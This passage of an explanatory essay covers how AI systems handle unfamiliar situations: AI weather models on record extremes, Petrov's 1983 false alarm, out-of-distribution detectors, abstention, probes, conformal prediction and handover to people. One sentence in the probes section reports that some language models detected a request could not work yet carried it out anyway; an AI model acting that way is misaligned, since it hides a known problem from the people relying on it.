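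The ranking depended on the score. HRES generally came first when only observed records counted. On a score that included false alarms, it did worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. However, that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which favours cautious forecasts. A third method corrects each model's tendency to forecast too high or too low, then measures how much information about extremes remains. By this measure, HRES had no consistent advantage. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, an earlier 2026 study, applied the same method to other forecasts and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record-level thresholds.

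A forecaster would still have to correct GraphCast's raw output in a record heatwave, because the temperatures it predicts are usually too low.

### Which version of the past counts as true

Researchers have no perfect measurement of the weather in every grid cell, so they have to choose a reconstruction to score forecasts against. The usual choices are ERA5 and the starting states of ECMWF's forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting states, but only 317,268 were in both.

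The choice of reference data can reverse a result. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi for 2020. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had smaller errors when the reference was its own starting states. For heat, the reversal remained even among records that both HRES and the AI model had correctly forecast, so selecting observed extremes can't be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this selection problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, and also scored cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES stayed ahead, but that check doesn't remove the dependence on the reference.

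The result for wind is more robust, because HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reconstruction Van Velthoven and colleagues used. But the selection problem still applies, and the AI models did better than HRES when measured against ERA5 on wind records that both had forecast.

### Forecasts that state probabilities

Newer AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated probability of a record is 30%. Weather centres have long run ensembles with physics-based models, so researchers can compare the two kinds of ensemble directly.

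A suitable score for such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. Exaggerating therefore makes the expected score worse, provided that the researchers count every case and not only the records.

Wessel and colleagues scored heat forecasts for 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better, respectively, than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than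 every physics-based member had predicted 12 hours earlier.

A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, closed part of that gap by reducing the ensemble's complete misses to 9–16%. The corrected ensemble's Brier score for records was still worse than those of the AI models.

These figures use ECMWF's starting states as the truth, and both AI models had trained on such data. The results were mixed against ERA5. The AI models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent check. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half. But about half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles.

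Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. They scored the forecasts against ERA5, using a measure that covers both the chance of a record and its size. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Three also beat it on wind, by 16–19%, but a small version of GenCast did 29% worse. The advantages shrank at longer lead times, and for wind they mostly disappeared at the most extreme thresholds.

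For heat, WeatherNext 2's advantage grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record, the opposite of what a cap would produce. However, much of this came from false alarms by the physics-based ensemble, which predicted the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 cases in the data were that extreme, and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones by a related score. On the most extreme cold records that occurred, by contrast, WeatherNext 2's average error score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

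So AI models can forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature. However, single-valued AI forecasts still understate records, and the evidence on extreme wind is mixed.

### Cyclones again

The newer models also forecast cyclones well, though their winds are often too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's ensemble on 41 cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of the storms, WeatherNext 2 gave the actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. It underestimated peak winds but reproduced the link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the two, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

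AI forecasts can avoid underestimating winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

Neither result contradicts the experiment with the missing cyclones, because these models had strong cyclones in their training data. The forecaster's dilemma doesn't undermine that experiment either. The experiment compared versions of the same model on the same storms, so any tendency to understate selected extremes should have affected all the versions. But it used only one fairly old model, which gives single-valued forecasts. A probabilistic model trained without strong cyclones might at least give some warning.

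### Why some of the skill carried over

Record-breaking weather in one place is often ordinary in another. London first reached 40 °C in 2022, but Seville had already done so. AI weather models train on data from the whole world, so many of the records in these studies were new only for their grid cell. The models' successes on local records are therefore good evidence of transfer between places, but little evidence of how the models would handle a storm or heatwave beyond anything in the global data.

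The transfer works because the physics is the same everywhere. Rising moist air produces rain over Dubai in the same way as it does over Florida. GraphCast also uses the same network weights for different regions, which encourages it to learn relationships that hold in all of them. The camera-trap networks could reuse less of what they learned at each location, because a background that appears with coyotes at one camera may appear with bobcats at another. Even in weather, transfer requires a similar physical process and not just one similar measurement, as the low-pressure storms outside the tropics showed.

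Probabilities also let a forecast include an extreme outcome without predicting it outright. Suppose a city can spend $1 million on precautions that would prevent $20 million of harm from record heat. It should act whenever the chance of a record is above 5%, but it can't tell from a single forecast of 39 °C whether the chance is 1% or 25%.

A larger ensemble is more likely to include rare outcomes. If an event has a 1% chance and each member is an independent draw from the possible futures, the chance that none of 50 members includes it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 1,000 members, which WeatherNext Cyclones can produce, that chance is about 0.004%. But if the model can't generate a certain kind of storm, adding members won't help. In the experiment with the missing cyclones, none of the thousands of forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures, even though they started from slightly different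 conditions.

### Simulating the missing extremes

A physics-based model can provide examples of weather that are missing from the whole world's history, but an ordinary simulation would need far too much computation to produce a once-in-10,000-years heatwave. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, use a fast AI model to find such events sooner. They run 400 physics-based simulations side by side and use the AI model at intervals to forecast which are heading towards extreme heat. They then copy those simulations and stop some of the others, tracking the copies so that they can still calculate how rare each heatwave is.

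The method was tested on PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs fast enough to check the results against 50,000 ordinary simulations. An AI model trained on 100 simulated years gave wrong estimates when it generated the heatwaves itself, even for heat that returns every few decades. When the same AI model was used to guide the physics-based simulations, the estimates were accurate for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, and the rarest ones took less computation by a factor of up to about 100. The AI model only had to rank the simulations by how likely they were to produce an unprecedented heatwave, not predict its size correctly.

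Developers could add the resulting heatwaves or storms to an AI model's training data. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether this improves the AI model's forecasts. Any error in the physics-based model would also carry over into the new examples.

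## Detecting an unfamiliar situation and handing over control

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to decide whether to report an attack. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the computers rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He reported a malfunction anyway, and when nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from unusual clouds, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*.

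Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports that his training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so a handful of missiles seemed strange, and that he didn't completely trust the new system. Radar operators told him they had registered nothing. He was also suspicious because the alert was so clear, having passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks. But he was never certain, and he later put the odds at 50-50.

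Oko did not use machine learning, so this was not a case of a model failing outside its training data. But Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that systems built from hand-written rules also tend to do badly in novel situations. Petrov used knowledge unrelated to satellite images to judge that Oko's report was implausible, which the system could not do.

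### No real attacks to learn from

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that an early-warning model would have to train on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones, and that this raises the risk of accidents. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) makes the same point about rare military events in general. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that peacetime data differ from crisis data.

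Paul Scharre, who led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, raised another concern in a debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025). A warning system might be accurate throughout peacetime and go wrong only in a crisis, after people had learned to trust it.

The lack of data affects some parts of the task more than others. Countries test missiles, so recordings of real launches exist, and satellites gather peacetime images every day. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack by an enemy trying to conceal it. Even the peacetime data can have gaps. The alignment of sun, clouds and satellites in 1983 was rare enough that a detector's training data might not have included it.

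AI systems can adapt to some new situations, so Scharre's further claim that they "are terrible at adapting to novelty" is too sweeping. AI weather models forecast Dubai's record rain from what they had learned about storms elsewhere. A language model trained on texts about nuclear strategy could probably explain why a first strike with five missiles makes little sense. It is less clear that it would raise this point unprompted when every reading indicated an attack, since chatbots that can explain how a car wash works still advised people to walk there to get their cars washed.

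The main counterargument is that people have no experience of nuclear attacks either, and often make mistakes in a crisis. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal errors. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm, because they were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. So although his decision is evidence that a person can show restraint, it is weak evidence that people usually do. Brookings concedes that very good AI might show restraint in such a case, perhaps more than some people would.

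Speed is another argument for using AI. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who debated Scharre, pointed out that a long-range missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so faster analysis would leave more time for the decision. Neither she nor Scharre wanted a computer to decide whether to launch. Even a warning system that only advises people would be much safer if it could flag situations in which its output is unreliable.

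### Three signs that an input is unfamiliar

An OOD detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces a number z for each of its K labels, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(label k) = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is below, say, 0.7. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this simple method is still competitive with the most elaborate ones.

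A second method measures distance. Just before its last layer, a network represents the input as a list of numbers, h. The developer works out the average list μ for each label in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the examples spread around those averages. The detector then finds the label for which the squared distance

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

is smallest. If h were a single number, d would be the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest average.

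The third method compares several models trained on the same examples from different random starting values. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 that disagreed much more often about objects in unusual positions than about ordinary photographs.

All three can fail. A blurred photograph of a pet may get probabilities of 50% for "cat" and 50% for "dog" even if the training data contained many blurred pets. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. Low confidence means that the model can't choose between its labels, which doesn't imply that all of them are wrong.

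The distance score fails because a network learns mainly the features that help it separate its own labels. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal values for the two overlapped heavily. The distance score separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

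Sometimes the internal values do differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the detector gives too much weight to irrelevant values. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of values that best exposed a particular set of unfamiliar pictures, the AUC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them well without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will come.

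Comparing models' answers exposes errors much better when the models make different mistakes than when they make the same one. AlexNet and Inception-v3 both failed on nearly all randomly posed objects, but they seldom gave the same wrong label, so comparing them would have revealed many of the failures. In contrast, five vision-language models asked about a five-legged dog would usually all give the same wrong answer.

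Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs is a mistake with no easy fix, and that larger models, more data and groups of models don't solve the problem. This is a convincing argument against relying on such a detector, but an imperfect detector can still be useful, and they accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. They don't say that detection is impossible, and Zhao's proof, which uses two worlds that differ only in the right answers for unseen inputs, doesn't rule it out either. A detector only has to identify inputs that are unlike the training data, and the training data contain information about that.

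A model can also be right about an unfamiliar situation. Two AI models forecast Dubai's rain well, even though it was unprecedented for the region. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar situation would lead people to discard good forecasts, so for many uses it is better to predict the model's errors directly.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Suppose a program tells cats from dogs by weight alone, and the dog's score exceeds the cat's by

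gap = 0.5 × (weight in kg − 8)

With two labels, the softmax probability of "dog" is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). An animal of 8 kg gets 50%, one of 10 kg gets 73% and one of 20 kg gets 99.8%. A 1,000 kg car is also labeled "dog", with a probability that differs from 100% only after more than 200 decimal places. The program's confidence is highest for the object least like its training examples, because confidence here measures distance from the boundary between cats and dogs.

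Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network behaves in the same way. ReLU networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each one its scores are straight-line functions of the input. If we multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the scores are

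f(αx) = αVx + a

where V and a are fixed. Unless two labels tie for the lead, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. The proof needs only a weak condition on V and applies to almost every direction x.

A rule that makes the network decline when its confidence is low can't catch these inputs, because its confidence on them is high. The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, since pixel brightness has a maximum, but Hein and colleagues note that the same idea can produce confident mistakes within that limit.

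Classifiers can be designed or trained to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In an older design, the radial basis function network, each label's score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the scores approach zero and every label gets the same probability. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a mixture of real pictures and random noise, with a penalty for being confident about the noise. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated collections of pictures, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class also stops confidence from growing without limit, because that class dominates far from the training data.

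These repairs work best on inputs that look nothing like the training data. An overturned bus is harder to detect because it has the colours, edges and wheels of a familiar vehicle. Li and colleagues found that neither training on examples of unfamiliar inputs nor adding an "unseen" class solved the general problem.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, and that one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Out of a million inputs:

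| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are correct. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

Benchmarks can hide this problem. If half of the inputs in a test set are unfamiliar, 95% of the same detector's alarms are right. The AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

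The harm from so many false alarms depends on what happens after each one. A robot that pauses for half a second on 5% of its movements loses little time. A company that sends 5% of a million cases to human experts needs them to examine 50,000 cases. Only about one in 527 of those cases will contain a real problem, so the experts may well stop looking carefully.

A second source of evidence helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If two independent detectors each have the rates above and the system acts only when both raise an alarm, about 90 of the 2,590 remaining alarms are real, or 3.5%. Two detectors that use the same network's internal values are unlikely to be independent. The radar operators gave Petrov a separate reading, and the Soviet Union later dealt with the fault by cross-checking against a satellite in a different orbit.

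The same arithmetic supports Petrov's scepticism. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack was one in 1,000 per year, and the system gave a false alarm once every ten years. Even if it never missed an attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The true figures are unknown, and high tension in 1983 may have made an attack more likely, but an alert with the "highest" reliability can still be far more likely to be false than true.

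A detector that is nearly useless for single inputs can still show that conditions have changed. Out of 1,000 familiar inputs, the detector above should flag about 50, give or take 7. If a snowstorm makes 10% of inputs unfamiliar, it will flag about 140, which is far too many to be chance, even though nobody can tell which of the alarms are real. Counting alarms works for weather, new cameras and other changes that affect many inputs at once, but not for a single overturned trailer.

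### Declining to answer

Abstention is a system's declining to answer or act when it is likely to be wrong. It lowers the error rate among the remaining answers but leaves some cases for somebody else. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with these results:

| Model's confidence | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 6 |
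| Medium | 300 | 30 |
| Low | 100 | 50 |

If the system answers every question, its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 8.6%. If it declines the low-confidence questions, coverage falls to 90% and the error rate to 4%. If it also declines the medium-confidence questions, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate to 1%.

The best threshold depends on costs. If a wrong answer costs $100 and asking an expert costs $5, the model should decline whenever its chance of error is above 5%, which here means answering only the high-confidence questions. This rule depends on the 1%, 10% and 50% error rates staying the same. If the questions change and about 20% of the model's high-confidence answers become wrong, the model will still give all of those wrong answers under the same rule.

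In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rules work when the questions change. They trained more than 2,000 probes, small models that use a language model's internal values to predict whether its answer is right. Their score measures how good the remaining answers are when the least certain ones are discarded first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and discarding at random scores 0. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions with short answers.

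| Method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a range of other datasets | Trained on one dataset for another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Two-layer probe on attention | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.36 |
| Probability of the model's own answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The two probes did equally well on familiar questions, so an ordinary test would give no reason to prefer either. After the largest change, the attention probe was worse than random, and a system that used it to decide when to abstain would have kept the worse answers. The simple probe also lost half its score. On unfamiliar short-answer data, with one exception across the two language models tested, no probe did better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

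That probability did not fall with the shift because it is computed without a probe and so doesn't depend on a probe's training data. But the questions may all have been of kinds that Llama itself had often seen, so the result doesn't show that a language model's own confidence holds up on questions unfamiliar to the model.

Longer answers were harder to assess. The simple probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was no better than chance, even on familiar data. The probe's score fell less, from 0.33 to between 0.08 and 0.14, when another language model judged which answers were right.

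Probes trained separately on each dataset could still do well, so the information needed to spot errors was still there, but the relation between the internal values and correctness had changed. The probes had evidently learned signs of error partly specific to their training questions, much as the pneumonia networks learned signs of the hospital. Stacey and colleagues tested only two fairly small open models, so the strongest models may give better signals. A good signal also has to affect what the system does, and some language models detected that a request could not work but carried it out anyway.

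### Guarantees that depend on the distribution

Conformal prediction attaches a statistical guarantee to any model, even a poor one. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. The developer sets aside some examples that the model did not train on, say 99, and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The developer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, q. For a new input, the set contains every answer that would score at most q if it were the right one.

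The guarantee holds if the new case is drawn from the same distribution as the 99 others, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. A system can use the size of the set to decide whether to abstain, for example by answering only when the set contains a single answer.

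If the distribution changes, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose q is 0.8, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. A model looking at a five-legged dog might give "four" a probability of 99% and "five" 0.5%. The set would contain only "four", so the output would be wrong but look as certain as possible. If all the pictures were like this, the sets would contain the right answer 0% of the time instead of 90%.

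Even without any shift, the guarantee can be true but unhelpful, because it is an average over all cases. If one case in 10,000 is of a rare kind, the method can be wrong on every such case and still be right 90% of the time overall.

Developers can restore the guarantee after some shifts by weighting the saved examples according to how much more common each kind has become. They can use the same correction in training, and in both uses it fails for any kind of case missing from the examples.

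### Stopping or switching to simpler rules

After an alarm, the system needs a fallback. Stopping is the easiest to build. It suits a chatbot, a photo classifier or a robot arm that isn't holding anything fragile, because the task can wait. It is much worse for a machine in a busy shared space, as when Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco blackout, and an aircraft in flight can't do it.

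Another option is to switch to a simpler system that follows written rules. A car might slow down, keep its lane and pull over at the first safe place. Engineers can inspect such rules and test them more thoroughly than a large neural network, and the rules don't depend on training data. But they only cover situations that somebody anticipated. A rule to pull over is no help in a tunnel without a hard shoulder, and Oko's false alarm shows that a system without machine learning can also fail in an unforeseen situation.

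A fallback works best if it fails for different reasons from the main system. Physics-based models are a good fallback for AI weather models because they don't depend on past heatwaves. But newer AI models are often more accurate even for record-breaking weather, so a forecaster can't simply switch to a physics-based model whenever the weather looks extreme.

### Handing over to a person

A person can use knowledge that the system lacks, as Petrov did. But people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, a problem known as automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automated aids made more mistakes. They missed problems that the aid didn't report, and they followed the aid even when their training suggested that the plane might be in danger.

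In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. A human had to approve each decision to fire, but this did not prevent the deaths because the crews trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

People may also lack the time to check. Chatham House cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies targets, did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. A handover can succeed only if

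time to detect the problem + time for the person to understand it + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, asks its driver to take over 60 metres before an obstacle. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 29 metres, which leaves the driver 31 metres, or roughly 1.6 seconds, to react. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and understand the scene will hit the obstacle at full speed. Uber's car in Tempe alerted its distracted operator far too late for her to prevent the crash.

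A person taking over from a machine needs to understand what it is doing as well as have control. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had manual control of their aircraft when it crashed in 2009, killing everyone on board. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the crash partly to the crew's failure to understand how the automated systems would respond. They add that people who rely on automation can lose the skills they need to take over. Because supervisors get the least practice with systems that rarely require a handover, those systems are the hardest to take over.

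People can also distrust machines too much. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and lost confidence in it faster than in a person after a mistake. People are likely to lose confidence in a detector in a similar way if nearly all its alarms are false. Petrov's distrust of a new system was fortunate, but it would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

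Training can help. Patriot crews now practise on scenarios in which the automation is wrong. An employer can also mix test cases into ordinary work. Supervisors then see failures often enough to keep looking for them, and the employer can measure how many they catch.

### When no fallback is safe

Sometimes every available action, including doing nothing, could be disastrous. A car that detects an obstacle too late to brake, with traffic on both sides, has no safe option, and even a perfect alarm at that moment would not help. The car has to take precautions earlier, for example by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see.

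Nuclear warning has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Reporting a false attack could start a war, and dismissing a real one could leave a country unable to respond. Horowitz and colleagues call this the "always-never dilemma", because a military must always be able to launch but never do so by mistake. Handing the decision to a person doesn't remove the dilemma, because the person faces the same two risks. Petrov needed 23 minutes to be sure that the alarm was false. According to AI Frontiers, the time for a decision has traditionally been roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could reduce it to less than ten.

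A country can make it safer to wait for proof of an attack without improving its warning system. If its leaders are confident that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike, they can wait and still retaliate. Horowitz therefore expects such countries to take fewer risks with AI. Countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike have more reason to automate their response, and less time to find out that an alarm was false.
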